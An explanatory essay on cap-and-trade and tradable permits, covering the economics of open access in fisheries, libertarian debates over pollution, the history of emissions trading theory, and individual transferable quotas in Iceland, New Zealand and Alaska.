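# Tradable permits and cap-and-trade: turning shared air, water and fish into enforceable shares

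## Why shared air, water and fish have no line to respect

Cap-and-trade regulates the use of something that many people share and nobody owns. A government, or a group of governments, sets a legal limit, called a cap, on total use over a given period. It divides the cap into shares, gives or sells them to users, and lets the holders trade them. For air, a share is usually an allowance, which is a permit to emit one unit of a pollutant. The holder surrenders the allowance after emitting that unit. Iceland and New Zealand divide up their annual fish catches in much the same way, and Australia divides the water of its largest river system. Economists worked out the idea in the 1960s, and governments have since used it against acid rain, chemicals that thin the ozone layer and, in Europe, carbon dioxide.

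A field has an owner and a boundary, and a stranger can usually see when he has crossed it. The atmosphere, the oceans, groundwater and wild animals mostly have neither. According to Rose (2015), in *Liberty, Property, Environmentalism*, this is usually because they are "so large or diffuse or distant" that individual property rights do not reach them. Anyone may use them and no one may exclude anyone else, which is called open access. For most of history, the standard example was fishing on the high seas.

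Open access differs from common ownership, though economists confused the two for years. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, argued that a commons in the old sense did have owners, who held equal rights of use and kept outsiders off. English villages that feared overgrazing gave each user a quota of animals, for example one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese, and called the practice stinting. So people were dividing a limit into shares long before economists studied the idea, at least where neighbours could check each other's animals.

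These resources are of two kinds. A stock is a renewable quantity that people draw on, such as the lobsters off Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada. A sink is a part of nature that absorbs waste, such as the atmosphere taking up carbon dioxide from a coal-fired power station. A river is both when one town drinks from it and a town upstream empties its drains into it. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) described pollution as the same problem in reverse, in which people put something in instead of taking something out, and each polluter bears only part of the cost of his own waste. Hardin thought private property could protect a pasture, but that air and water "cannot readily be fenced".

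### Eighty boats where forty would do

Karpoff (2021) points out that the explanation of why open access ends in overuse is older than Hardin's essay. One of the clearest versions grew out of a study of lobster fishing. In the summer of 1951, Canada's fisheries department hired H. Scott Gordon, a young economist from Ottawa, to survey the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, have reconstructed the work from Gordon's papers. Gordon found that the lobster catch had not risen in years, although the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially, and that the fishermen were earning little.

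In Gordon's *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), a man deciding whether to buy a fishing boat looks at what the average boat earns. (Gordon's "common property" is what later writers call open access.) He has no reason to consider how much his boat will add to the total catch, or how much of his own catch others would otherwise have taken. As long as the average boat earns more than it costs, people keep coming, until no surplus is left. Economists call this lost surplus rent. It is the revenue that remains after all the costs of fishing, and an owner of the fishing ground would have collected it. Gordon argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation in fisheries is a sign that the resources of the sea "yield no economic rent".

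Let E be fishing effort (roughly, the number of boats), L the catch and P the fish population. Gordon wrote P = a − bL, so that a bigger catch leaves fewer fish, and L = cEP, so that the same boats catch less when fish are scarcer. Here a is the population with no fishing, and b and c are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives L = caE/(1 + cbE), a curve that rises ever more slowly as boats join. Cost is a straight line, qE. If fishing pays at all, the curve starts out above the line, and the gap between them widens to a maximum, then narrows until they cross. A sole owner would stop adding boats where the gap is widest, but under open access boats keep joining until the curve meets the line.

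An example with round numbers shows how far apart those two points can be. Suppose E boats together earn 100E − E², and each boat costs 20 to run.

| Boats | Total revenue | Revenue per boat | Total cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2,400 | 60 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 41 | 2,419 | 59 | 820 | 1,599 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 80 | 1,600 | 20 | 1,600 | 0 |

Total profit is greatest at 40 boats, but the owner of a 41st still gains by fishing. He takes in 59 and pays 20, which leaves him 39 better off. Total revenue rises by only 19, because the other 40 of his takings comes from the first 40 boats, each of which now earns 59 instead of 60. Other owners also gain by joining, so boats keep entering until there are 80. Each then takes in exactly the 20 it costs, and the whole profit of 1,600 is gone. If the price of fish is fixed, the 80 boats also land a third fewer fish than the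 40 did.

That drop in the catch comes from Milner Schaefer, an American biologist who added fish reproduction to the model in 1957. Parent and colleagues show that Gordon had left it out, and his original curve flattens but never turns down. In Schaefer's model, growth is logistic: a fish population P grows by rP(1 − P/K) a year, where K is its maximum size, and grows fastest at half of K. If the catch cEP equals that growth, then P = K(1 − cE/r) and the catch is cKE − (c²K/r)E², which has the same shape as 100E − E². Past a certain number of boats (50 in the example), more fishing means a smaller catch every year.

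Real fleets are more complicated. Boats have different costs, prices change, and Gordon conceded that his model needed figures nobody yet had, such as the size of the fish population before fishing began. But the direction of the result is the same whatever those figures are, as long as anyone can enter the fishery and each boat's catch makes the remaining fish harder to find.

### A rule against crossing boundaries

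The owner of boat 41 cost the other fishermen 40, but he cut no nets and took no fish that belonged to anyone, so it is hard to say what he did wrong. Much of law and everyday morality rests on a rule about boundaries, which is to leave other people's bodies and belongings alone unless they agree. Libertarian philosophers rely on this rule more than anyone, and the debate over their views has shown most clearly where it fails.

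Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, pictured rights as borders around a person and his property, which others may cross only with consent. In the tradition he was defending, the size of the crossing doesn't matter, so stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, imagines a pollutant given off by cars, planes, lawnmowers and toaster factories, whose only effect is to make people's skin itch once a year. If I own my skin and nobody may touch it without my permission, then everyone who drives has wronged me. And if the size of the harm is irrelevant, justifying each speck of the pollutant should take as much social good as justifying the taking of one of my kidneys. Sobel concludes that the rule would shut down much of the world's economy. In a companion paper, *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*,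 he adds that it might forbid any fire unless everyone it could affect consents.

Murray Rothbard, an American economist and anarchist, defended this strict reading. He wanted the courts to stop anyone from putting pollutants into the air, and compared complaints about the cost to the arguments of slave owners. A 2009 commentary at the economics site Econlib raises the problem of breathing, since people exhale carbon dioxide on each other without asking. If Rothbard exempted breath because the amount is too small to matter, a factory owner could claim the same exemption for the smoke from his chimney.

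The alternative is to read the rule loosely, so that it covers only emissions that injure some identifiable person. Rothbard himself moved toward this reading in a later article. He kept the absolute right to clean air but required the victim of any invisible pollutant to prove actual harm, and to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant caused it. Econlib notes that when a million people pollute at once, no victim can ever meet that test, so none of the polluters is held liable.

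Nozick had seen the same gap. Suppose a factory imposes a cost of twenty cents on every person in the United States. In a country of 200 million people, the damage is 40 million dollars, but no single victim would gain by suing. If a thousand factories do this, each person loses 200 dollars, but no one factory is worth suing. Similarly, acts that are each too unlikely to cause harm to worry anybody can be dangerous together, yet Nozick thought it "unnecessarily stringent to ban each and every component act". He considered setting a minimum, so that an act violates someone's rights only if its expected harm (the probability times the size) exceeds some figure. But the tradition he worked in sets no minimum, since it treats even the theft of a pin as a violation of rights, and he could not find a principled way to choose one.

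In *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, Railton (1985) argued that theories of natural property rights in the style of John Locke are far too strict about pollution and possibly too lax about risks that happen not to cause damage. He thought the proposed repairs mostly raised more problems than they solved.

The problem is even clearer with fish than with smoke. If nobody owns the fish in the sea, even the eightieth boat can fish without crossing anyone's boundary. If everybody owns them together, every catch crosses everybody's boundary, starting with the first boat's. Either way, the 41st boat crosses no boundary that the 40th didn't.

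Nozick's own solution was to let people cross a border without prior consent, in some cases, if they pay for the damage afterwards. Airlines would pay the people living under the flight path. He suggested letting lawyers sue on behalf of the whole public and share out the proceeds. This would limit pollution indirectly, by making polluters pay for the damage they cause, and it might well work for aircraft noise. Courts would struggle to apply it to pollution that has millions of sources and many victims who are not yet born. Nozick also limited his discussion to property damage and left out unowned things that people enjoy, such as a clear sky, so it doesn't cover an open-access fish stock either.

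Others have looked to give and take. In *A New Essay on Libertarianism and Pollution* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2014), Matt Zwolinski, a philosopher sympathetic to libertarianism, reported on his survey of attempts by Nozick, Rothbard and Eric Mack to deal with pollution. He concluded that none entirely succeeds, but that all three aim at something like "live and let live", a principle that an English judge, Baron Bramwell, set out in 1862. The principle is sensible for neighbours with bonfires, but it doesn't limit the total amount of smoke, because it lets everyone have an ordinary fire, however many people there are.

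Since 2022, researchers have been publishing on boundary-respecting AI, a proposed kind of AI whose safety rule is not to cross the boundaries of people and other protected systems without consent. The rule has the same problem with shared air, water and fish. If such an AI ran a power station or a trawler fleet, the rule would either stop it from operating at all or set no limit on how much it burned or caught.

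### Drawing the line on purpose

Nozick also considered the economist John Dales's 1968 proposal that governments sell transferable rights to pollute in specified amounts. In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he praises the plan as elegant but regrets that it "involves central decision as to the desirable total amount of pollution". It does, but it is hard to see how anyone could avoid such a decision, because nothing in the smoke itself shows when one more chimney is too many.

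Dales did not propose that anyone should own the air or the water themselves. He wanted people to hold rights to "the use of air and water", a phrase that Nives Dolšak quotes in a chapter of Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012). Shares of this kind are entitlements: legally recognised shares of a capped total, whether or not the law calls them property. Getting from open access to entitlements takes five steps:

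1. Set a total.
2. Divide it into shares.
3. Assign the shares to particular holders.
4. Measure what each holder uses.
5. Punish use beyond the share.

In the fishery above, a government could cap the year's catch at 2,400 worth of fish, divide that into 40 shares of 60, give one share to each of 40 boats, weigh what they land and fine any boat that exceeds its share. A boat that lands 61 would then have crossed a line by an amount everyone can state. Trading is a further step, meant to move the shares to whoever can make the best use of them.

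American power stations have been subject to a scheme of this type for sulfur dioxide. Tietenberg explains in *The Evolution of Emissions Trading* that an audit at the end of each year compares a utility's emissions with its allowances. A utility that has emitted too much pays a penalty on every excess ton and forfeits the same number of allowances the following year. The regulator doesn't have to identify who was harmed or trace the pollution to them.

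Any of the steps can go wrong. Dolšak points out that scientists are less able to determine a safe total for more complicated resources, and that influential users lobby over both the total and how it is divided. The last two steps matter so much because a cap that restores profit also gives people more reason to break it. In the boat example, an outsider who sneaks in as boat 41 under the cap clears 39, while the last boat in under open access cleared nothing. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten and he keeps his fish, the fine has to exceed 390 to make cheating unprofitable.

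Governments have been trying these steps for about half a century, on fish, rivers, refrigerants and smoke. Their record can show whether the steps create an effective limit, meaning that users stay within the cap and the cap stays within what the sea or the air can bear.

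## The idea of tradable pollution rights, 1960–1974

In 1960, governments wanted to control smoke through direct rules, such as a limit on what each chimney could emit, while most economists who thought about the problem wanted a tax. Tietenberg (2010), in *Cap-and-Trade*, calls the two views "worlds apart".

A. C. Pigou, a Cambridge economist of the early twentieth century, proposed a tax on pollution. For each tonne, the government charges polluters the value of the harm the last tonne does to everyone else, and they cut back until a further cut would cost more than the harm it prevents. Somebody therefore has to put a figure on the harm, and measuring the present harm isn't enough. The tax should equal the harm the last tonne would do once pollution had fallen to its best level, and nobody has ever observed that level. Tradable permits came out of attempts to get around this difficulty.

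### Coase's bargain

Ronald Coase, a British economist working in America, published *The Problem of Social Cost* in 1960. He argued that harm is mutual, since a factory's smoke harms its neighbours and stopping the smoke harms the factory. If the law makes clear who holds the right to the air and lets the holder sell it, the right should end up with whoever values it most.

Suppose a factory saves $500 by letting out smoke that costs the laundry next door $300. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory can buy that right for, say, $400, and both gain. If the factory has a right to emit, the laundry would offer at most $300 to stop the smoke, and the factory would refuse because it saves $500 by emitting. The factory emits the smoke in both cases, and the law determines only who bears the cost.

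Coase's solution works for two neighbours but rarely for a city of a million people. Crocker (1968), in *Some Economics of Air Pollution Control*, explained that one resident can rarely raise enough money to make a factory cut its smoke, and that if he did, everyone else would enjoy the cleaner air for nothing. So each resident waits for the others to pay, and nobody does. William Baumol and Wallace Oates, leading advocates of pollution taxes, concluded in *Instruments for Environmental Policy* that Coase's solution had "limited relevance to the major issues of environmental policy".

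### Crocker's air and Dales's water

Thomas Crocker was a doctoral student when he proposed a market in air pollution rights in 1966. His market included both of Coase's parties, the people who emit pollution and the people who breathe it. According to *Efficiency Without Optimality* (Berta, 2020), public standards would set a minimum and a maximum, and the two sides would trade within them. Bargaining would therefore partly determine the amount of pollution.

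Crocker also defined the rights by where the pollution ended up. Banzhaf (2020), in *A History of Pricing Pollution*, describes a system in which a plant would need permits for every region its smoke reached, but fewer per tonne if it stood further upwind. Some permits would be valid only in certain seasons or at certain hours.

Dales, who was studying the Great Lakes at the University of Toronto, proposed a much simpler plan in *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968). Each right allowed one ton of waste, and polluters could trade rights one for one, regardless of where they discharged the waste.

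Dales and Nozick also differed over who should decide the total amount of pollution. Nozick regretted that Dales's scheme required a central decision, but Dales had deliberately left the total entirely to politics. He worked through the pollution of an imaginary lake, with a table of every cost and benefit, then pointed out that he had solved the problem only by assuming he knew all the figures. Real boards don't know what a swim or a view is worth. So he gave up on finding the best amount of pollution and asked only how to reach a chosen amount cheaply. He wrote that "it is you and I who are going to elect the politicians", who would decide how much pollution there was.

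Dales saw that conservation groups might buy rights and leave them unused, but he didn't rely on them to do so. He described his market as one-way communication, in which the government tells polluters the total but cannot learn from the price of a right whether that total was wise.

Crocker soon came closer to this position. By 1968 he was recommending a fixed air standard combined with a charge on emitters. His reasons included free riding and gamesmanship. If the charge rises with the victims' losses, victims can gain by making themselves easier to hurt, such as by choosing materials or crops that smoke damages. The factory may respond by emitting more. Crocker thought that a standard set in advance, without reference to the damage, would prevent this, although it might not achieve the best level of pollution.

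Scholars dispute how much Crocker and Dales owed to Coase. Dales acknowledged a debt to him, but Berta points out that Dales never discussed Coase's bargaining. Banzhaf thinks their work resembles Coase's closely enough to justify the usual label, and reports that Coase was proud to take the credit. Banzhaf also finds that neither Crocker nor Dales cited Pigou in this work, while both cited Gordon's article on fishing. A factory using free air is in much the same position as a boat owner fishing in shared waters.

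Few economists took up the idea at first. Berta (2021), in *A note on the early history of emission trading*, found that even those promoting economic incentives against pollution received Dales's plan cautiously. Oates later recalled that he found the economics sound but doubted the plan's political prospects, since critics were already calling pollution taxes immoral and Dales wanted to put the environment up for sale.

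### Two plants and one price

Suppose two plants, A and B, each emit 100 tonnes, and the government caps their combined emissions at 100 tonnes. Together they must cut 100 tonnes. Each further tonne is harder to cut than the one before, so the cost of cutting one more tonne, called the abatement cost, rises by $1 for every tonne already cut at A and by $3 at B. Cutting x tonnes therefore costs x²/2 dollars at A and 3x²/2 at B.

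If the government orders each plant to cut 50 tonnes, A spends $1,250 and B spends $3,750, for a total of $5,000. A's last tonne costs $50 to cut and B's costs $150, so if A cut one more tonne and B one fewer, total pollution would be the same and the plants would together save about $100.

If each plant now receives 50 permits and can trade them, B will pay up to $150 for a permit, and A will sell one for anything above $50. They trade until cutting the next tonne costs the same at both plants, which happens when A has cut 75 tonnes and B has cut 25, at a permit price of $75. A has then sold 25 permits to B for $1,875. The cuts themselves cost $2,812.50 at A and $937.50 at B, for a total of $3,750, a quarter less than before.

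In general, the total cost of meeting a cap is lowest when cutting one more tonne costs the same at every plant. If these costs differ, moving a tonne of cuts from a plant where it costs more to one where it costs less saves money. Mathematically, the problem is to minimise the sum of the costs c_i(x_i), where x_i is the cut at plant i, subject to the cuts adding up to X. At the solution, every marginal cost c_i′(x_i) equals the same number λ, which is the permit price. The government doesn't need to know λ or anybody's costs beforehand.

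A tax of $75 a tonne would give the same result, since A would cut 75 tonnes and B 25 to avoid paying it. Baumol and Oates proved in 1971 that a uniform tax reaches any chosen target at the lowest cost, and the mathematics for permits is the same. But the right rate is hard to find. At $60, A cuts 60 tonnes and B cuts 20, so emissions come to 120 tonnes instead of 100. Dales called this way of finding the rate trial and error. Baumol and Oates were not worried, because an authority that missed its target could raise the rate.

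### Who gets the permits first

David Montgomery, a student of Kenneth Arrow, supplied the proof for permits. Arrow had shown in 1969 that markets could in theory deal with pollution if there were a separate market for each pair of polluter and victim. In *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, Montgomery (1972) observed that each of these markets would have only one buyer and one seller, so nothing would force them to trade at a competitive price. He reasoned that people usually don't care whose pollution they breathe, so one market could serve many buyers and sellers.

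He showed that such a market reaches the target at the lowest cost, and that, under certain conditions, the final pattern of emissions is the same whoever receives the permits first. In the example, A cuts 75 tonnes and B cuts 25 in all of these cases:

| Who gets the 100 permits | A's net cost | B's net cost | Government revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 each | $937.50 | $2,812.50 | 0 |
| All to A | −$2,812.50 | $6,562.50 | 0 |
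| All to B | $4,687.50 | −$937.50 | 0 |
| Government sells them all | $4,687.50 | $6,562.50 | $7,500 |

The reason is that a plant that uses a free permit gives up the $75 it could have earned by selling it, so it makes the same choice as a plant that has to buy one. Governments can therefore give permits to whichever industry is blocking the law without making the air dirtier or the cuts more expensive. That doesn't make the handout fair, as B's column shows.

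The result depends on three assumptions, one of which is competition. Real markets need many plants like A and B, because a single firm that holds enough permits can influence the price.

Another is that trading costs little. Suppose brokers' and lawyers' fees come to $20 for each permit traded. The plants then stop trading while their abatement costs are still $20 apart. If A started with all the permits, it cuts 70 tonnes and B cuts 30. If B started with them all, A cuts 80 and B cuts 20. The initial allocation now affects how much each plant pollutes, and both splits cost more than the one reached without fees, even before counting the fees.

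The third assumption is that a tonne does the same harm wherever it comes from. This holds for carbon dioxide, which mixes through the whole atmosphere, but often not for soot. Suppose a town lies closer to B, so a tonne from B pollutes it twice as much as a tonne from A. With equal cuts, the town gets 50 + 2 × 50 = 150 units of pollution. After A sells B 25 permits, total emissions are still within the cap, but the town gets 25 + 2 × 75 = 175 units.

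Montgomery had an answer to this too, which resembled Crocker's. He analysed permits for pollution at particular places, under which a plant needs permits for every place its smoke reaches. Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg (1983), in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*, explain that the first allocation makes no difference under these permits either. In the example, the cheapest way to hold the town at 150 units is for A to cut about 64 tonnes and B about 43. This costs about $4,820, so trading saves less than $200 of the original $5,000.

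This precision requires more paperwork, because a plant whose smoke reaches twenty monitored places has to buy permits in twenty markets. Montgomery's simpler alternative was a permit to emit, with a ban on any trade that raised pollution anywhere. Krupnick and colleagues point out that under this ban, trading leads to the cheapest pattern of emissions only from certain initial allocations of permits, and sometimes no such allocation exists. They proposed allowing any trade that keeps every place within its standard, even if the air somewhere gets a little worse.

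### Fixing the price or fixing the amount

Montgomery's proof takes the cap as given, so it doesn't help a government that is unsure what its cap will cost. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked what such a government should do if it can give only one instruction and can't change it for a while. It can fix the amount of clean-up and let the cost vary, or fix the price and let the amount vary. If it knew all the costs and benefits, both would give the same result.

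Let q be the amount of clean-up, with benefit B(q) and cost C(q). Close to the planned amount, the value of one more tonne of clean-up falls along a roughly straight line with slope B″, which is negative. The cost of one more tonne rises along another line, with slope C″. Let σ² be the variance of the government's error about that cost. Then the expected advantage of fixing the price is

Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″) = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

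If Δ is positive, the tax does better than the cap. Δ has the same sign as B″ + C″, so the tax is better when the cost line is steeper than the benefit line, and the cap is better when the benefit line is steeper.

Suppose clean-up turns out to cost θ more per tonne than expected. The ideal response is to reduce clean-up by θ/(C″ − B″). Polluters don't reduce it at all under a cap, and they reduce it by θ/C″ under a tax, which is too much. The slopes C″ and B″ determine which error is larger.

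The two plants can supply the numbers. Their combined abatement cost rises by 75 cents for every tonne cut, so C″ is 0.75. Suppose that a cut of 100 tonnes was the right target at the expected cost, but that costs turn out to be $15 a tonne higher or lower, with equal chances. These are the results when they are higher:

| Value of one more tonne cut | Best cut | Cut under a $75 tax | Cut under the cap | Loss under the tax | Loss under the cap |
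|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly constant (B″ = −0.25) | 85 | 80 | 100 | $12.50 | $112.50 |
| Changes fast (B″ = −3) | 96 | 80 | 100 | $480 | $30 |

The losses are the same size when costs are lower, so the tax is better by $100 in the first row and the cap is better by $450 in the second. The formula gives the same figures with σ² = 225.

Weitzman's example of a fast change is a river that is almost too polluted for swimming, where a little more waste would make it unfit but a little less would make hardly any difference. He also imagined an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Nobody would organize it by naming a price per flight and waiting to see who turned up, even though that would be efficient in one sense.

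The government's uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula because it hurts a tax and a cap equally, unless the costs and benefits of clean-up move together. If clean-up tends to be most expensive when it does the most good, a tax leads polluters to do less of it at the worst time, which favors the cap.

Trading doesn't settle the choice between a cap and a tax. In a footnote, Weitzman praised Dales's plan as a better way to divide a fixed total than giving each firm its own quota. But he noted that the government would still have to decide whether to fix the total directly or control it by setting a price.

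### Why not simply tax it?

The best argument for a tax concerns pollutants that build up slowly, above all carbon dioxide. The harm depends on the amount that has accumulated in the air over many decades, and one year's emissions add only a little to it. The last tonne of the year therefore does almost the same harm as the first, which puts carbon dioxide in the first row of the table. Holding each year's total fixed with a cap brings very little benefit, and the cost of doing so may swing wildly with the weather and the economy.

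A similar argument applies to fish. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) report that Weitzman returned to the question in 2002 and found that a tax beats tradable fishing quotas when regulators can't predict how many young fish will join the population. If few do, a quota may allow too large a catch. With a tax on the catch, boats stop fishing once fish become too scarce to be worth catching, so enough are left to breed.

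Defenders of caps can reply that the slope for carbon dioxide is flat only over a year or so. If the climate has thresholds, total emissions over fifty years matter a great deal, and a tax set slightly too low lets emissions exceed the intended total by a little more each year. Legislatures then have to keep raising the rate, which they find harder than Baumol and Oates supposed. A cap can also let emissions vary from year to year if firms may bank permits, saving unused ones when cuts are cheap and using them when cuts are expensive. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, a later extension of Weitzman's analysis, favours banking for pollutants that accumulate.

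Weitzman suspected that taxes go disastrously wrong more often than caps do. When the marginal cost curve is nearly flat, a small error in the tax produces a large error in the amount of pollution.

I think it would go too far to settle the matter on cost alone, but over a single year the case for taxing carbon dioxide is stronger than the case for permits. A tax doesn't give firms a definite share of emissions, though, because a firm that pays it may emit as much as it likes.

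Hybrid systems combine a limit on the quantity of permits with limits on their price. The government issues a fixed number of permits but will sell as many more as anyone wants at a ceiling price. It also sets a floor, usually by refusing to sell permits for less or by offering to buy them back at that price. Weitzman had mentioned a two-tiered price as one possibility but left it aside to keep the comparison simple.

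In the two-plant example, the permit price under a plain cap is $90 when costs are high and $60 when they are low. With a ceiling of $80 and a floor of $70, the plants buy about 13 extra permits when costs are high and cut about 87 tonnes, close to the ideal 85 in the first row of the table. The loss falls to about $1.40, compared with $12.50 under the tax and $112.50 under the cap. A well-chosen hybrid should never do worse than either a tax or a cap, because it works like a cap if the ceiling and floor are very far apart and like a tax if they are the same price.

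But those 13 extra permits allow 13 extra tonnes. With a price ceiling, the limit on emissions holds only while meeting it costs less than $80 a tonne. A government can subtract the extra permits from later years' caps, which protects the total over time if later governments don't put them back.

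## Fishing quotas in Iceland, New Zealand and Alaska from 1975

Until the 1970s, most governments couldn't cap catches at sea, because the waters were open to boats from every country. If Iceland had told its own boats to take less cod, British trawlers could have taken more. Iceland moved its fishing limit out from 4 nautical miles to 12 in 1958, to 50 in 1972 and to 200 in 1975. Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers, and the two countries clashed on and off until 1976. *Iceland's EU vote was really about fish* (Strong, 2026) traces Icelanders' present concern for their waters to these clashes, known as the Cod Wars.

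The United States claimed a 200-mile zone in 1977 and New Zealand in 1978. A government can shut foreign boats out of its zone and set a total allowable catch (TAC) there, the most that boats may catch from one fish stock in a year. Scientists advise on the TAC and ministers usually decide it.

### A cap without shares

A TAC protects the fish, if fishers keep to it, but it doesn't restore the profit lost to open access. Suppose the government in the earlier boat example lets anyone fish until the catch reaches the most profitable total, 2,400, and then closes the season. With 40 boats, each takes in 60 and spends 20, so newcomers join. If most of the cost comes from owning a boat, however few days it fishes, they keep joining until there are 120 boats, each taking in 20, compared with 80 boats under open access without a cap.

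The 120 boats also reach the limit three times as fast, so a nine-month season shrinks to three months. An owner who wants more than his 20 has to catch fish before the others do, and they respond in the same way. A cap with no individual shares nearly always starts this competition, which Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith call a race to fish. Their paper, *Slowing the race to fish*, describes how fishermen in this position invest too much in their boats.

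### A share of a changing total

An individual transferable quota (ITQ) is a tradable share of the annual total allowable catch (TAC). A person or firm with a 2 percent share of a 10,000-tonne TAC may land 200 tonnes that year, and can catch them in March or October without losing any to a faster boat.

Suppose the stock declines and the government cuts the TAC to 7,000 tonnes. Her 2 percent now gives her 140 tonnes. She can rent another 60 from someone else to keep her boat busy, but that person then has to catch 60 fewer.

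If the government had promised her a fixed 200 tonnes, and made similar promises to everyone else, holders would still have the right to land 10,000 tonnes. The government would have to buy back 3,000 tonnes or let the overfishing continue. At $2,000 a tonne, the cut would cost it $6 million. It could earn money by selling extra quota in good years, but when the stock was declining it would have a strong reason to delay the cut.

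Quotas set as a percentage of the total allowable catch (TAC) also give holders some reason to conserve fish, since their shares are worth more if the stock grows. But this incentive is limited, because a holder with 2 percent gets only about 2 percent of the benefit from a fish she leaves in the sea. She may well support a lower TAC, which restrains everyone, and still gain by cheating on her own quota.

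### Iceland

Iceland's herring stocks collapsed in the late 1960s. When herring fishing resumed in 1975, the government gave each boat a quota, which owners could trade from 1979.

Iceland first tried to control cod fishing by limiting the number of days trawlers could fish. The fleet kept growing, and the government cut the allowance from 323 days in 1977 to 215 in 1981. In 1984 it gave each boat a cod quota in proportion to its catches over the previous three years. But owners could choose a limit on days instead, and the smallest boats needed no quota, so the number of these boats grew. A general law of 1990 ended the option of a limit on days and made the quota shares permanent and freely tradable, although some small boats stayed outside the quota system for years.

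*Four Hundred Thousand Million*, in The Icelandic Times, puts a recent total allowable catch (TAC) for cod at 204,000 tonnes. Regulations in the official gazette, Stjórnartíðindi (2025), set aside 5.3 percent of the TAC for other purposes, mostly small boats and coastal villages, and divide the rest by quota share. A 1 percent share of the cod quota therefore allows its holder to catch about 1,930 tonnes. The gazette lists a TAC of zero for several stocks, so shares in those stocks provide no catch.

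Iceland's quota system still depends on its maritime border. In a referendum on 29 August 2026, 52.8 percent of voters rejected reopening talks on joining the European Union. Strong attributes the result mainly to fear of sharing control over the fish.

### New Zealand

New Zealand put more than two dozen species under individual transferable quotas (ITQs) on 1 October 1986. The government gave out the quotas free, according to past catches, as fixed tonnages that holders could keep indefinitely. Some coastal stocks were already in poor condition, so the government first spent more than NZ$40 million buying back catch rights. It planned to keep buying quota when a stock declined and to sell quota when one grew.

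That plan became too expensive because of orange roughy, a deep-water fish that can live for more than a century. Research in the late 1980s suggested that very large cuts were needed, and the government would have had to pay quota holders for every tonne. In 1990 New Zealand converted the quotas from tonnes to percentages of the total allowed catch. The government paid some compensation during the change, but quota holders have borne the cost of cuts since then.

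Under the 1986 bargain, some fishermen accepted smaller quotas without payment, in return for first claim on any later increase. This still causes trouble because, when the catch limit for one of those stocks rises, they receive extra shares and everyone else's percentage shrinks.

In the first allocation, the government also disregarded the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, in which the British Crown had promised Māori undisturbed possession of their fisheries. Shortly before 1986, the government had removed part-time fishermen, many of them Māori, from the industry, so they had no recent catches to qualify them for quota. Tribes went to court, and in 1987 the High Court stopped the government from bringing further species into the system.

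The New Zealand government had handed out quota as if nobody already owned the fish, and had to spend public money to settle Māori claims. An interim agreement in 1989 promised Māori 10 percent of the quota. In 1992 the government provided NZ$150 million to help Māori buy half of Sealord, one of the country's largest fishing companies, and promised them 20 percent of the quota for any species later added to the system. In return, Māori gave up their remaining commercial fishing claims. It took until 2004 to pass a law dividing the assets among the tribes.

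New Zealand officials now review a group of fish stocks twice a year. The June 2026 round covered 22 stocks, according to the New Zealand Government's *Feedback sought on catch limits and sustainability* (2026). Officials proposed large cuts for tarakihi, a popular local fish. It had not recovered as hoped after cuts in 2018, 2019 and 2022, possibly because warmer water had reduced the number of young fish. Snapper and trevally do well in warm water, and officials proposed raising their limits in one area. If the minister accepts such proposals, holders of tarakihi quota will lose part of their catch, and the government does not have to compensate them.

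### Alaska

A joint commission of the United States and Canada had limited the halibut catch for decades without dividing it among boats. By the early 1990s, the main grounds off Alaska opened for only two or three days a year. Crews fished through the night in any weather and abandoned lines they had no time to haul in. Most of a year's catch reached the docks within hours, so processors had to freeze it. Managers had to guess beforehand how much thousands of boats would catch in 24 hours. The season for sablefish, another valuable bottom fish, was also getting shorter.

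In 1995 the American government introduced ITQs for both fish. It gave free shares to people who had owned or leased boats that landed the fish between 1988 and 1990, in proportion to their catch in their best years over a longer period. Hired crew got none. The season grew to eight months, fishermen could wait out a storm, and buyers could get fresh halibut for most of the year. The number of boats landing halibut fell from about 3,450 in 1994 to about 2,060 in 1995.

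Many fishermen outside Alaska disliked its tradable quotas, and Congress banned new programmes of this kind from 1996 to 2002. Alaska's quotas remained, with rules that require many holders to be on board when their fish is caught and limit how much quota one person can hold.

The halibut season now runs from March to early December. But the halibut haven't flourished, and by the mid-2020s the catch limits were far below those of the early 2000s. Each holder's tonnage had fallen with them, as intended, because a quota is a share of the total allowable catch.

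### Slower fishing and more fish

Alaska is the standard success story, so it is a poor basis for judging the policy in general. In *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) paired each of 39 American fisheries that had switched to catch shares, a broader term that includes ITQs, with a similar fishery that had not. They then compared how the timing of landings changed in both. Any bad weather or rise in fish prices that spread out the season in one fishery should have done so in its pair too.

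The study found strong evidence that catch shares lengthen fishing seasons. Smith told Mongabay (2017) that nobody had shown this broadly and systematically before. The one exception was that boats catching several species may rush to catch the cheap ones to leave time for the valuable ones. The study left out fisheries without monthly records, including Alaskan crab, and fisheries run by individual states.

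Slower fishing is also safer. Lisa Pfeiffer and Trevor Gratz reported in 2016 that catch shares in a fishery on the American west coast had reduced the rate of fishing on very windy days by 79 percent.

The evidence that ITQs protect the fish themselves is weaker. The most influential study, *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham 2008), used records on 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. By 2003, 121 of them had ITQs. The study counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10 percent of its highest recorded catch up to then. In 2003, about 27 percent of the world's fisheries met that definition, and ITQ fisheries were about half as likely to meet it as the others.

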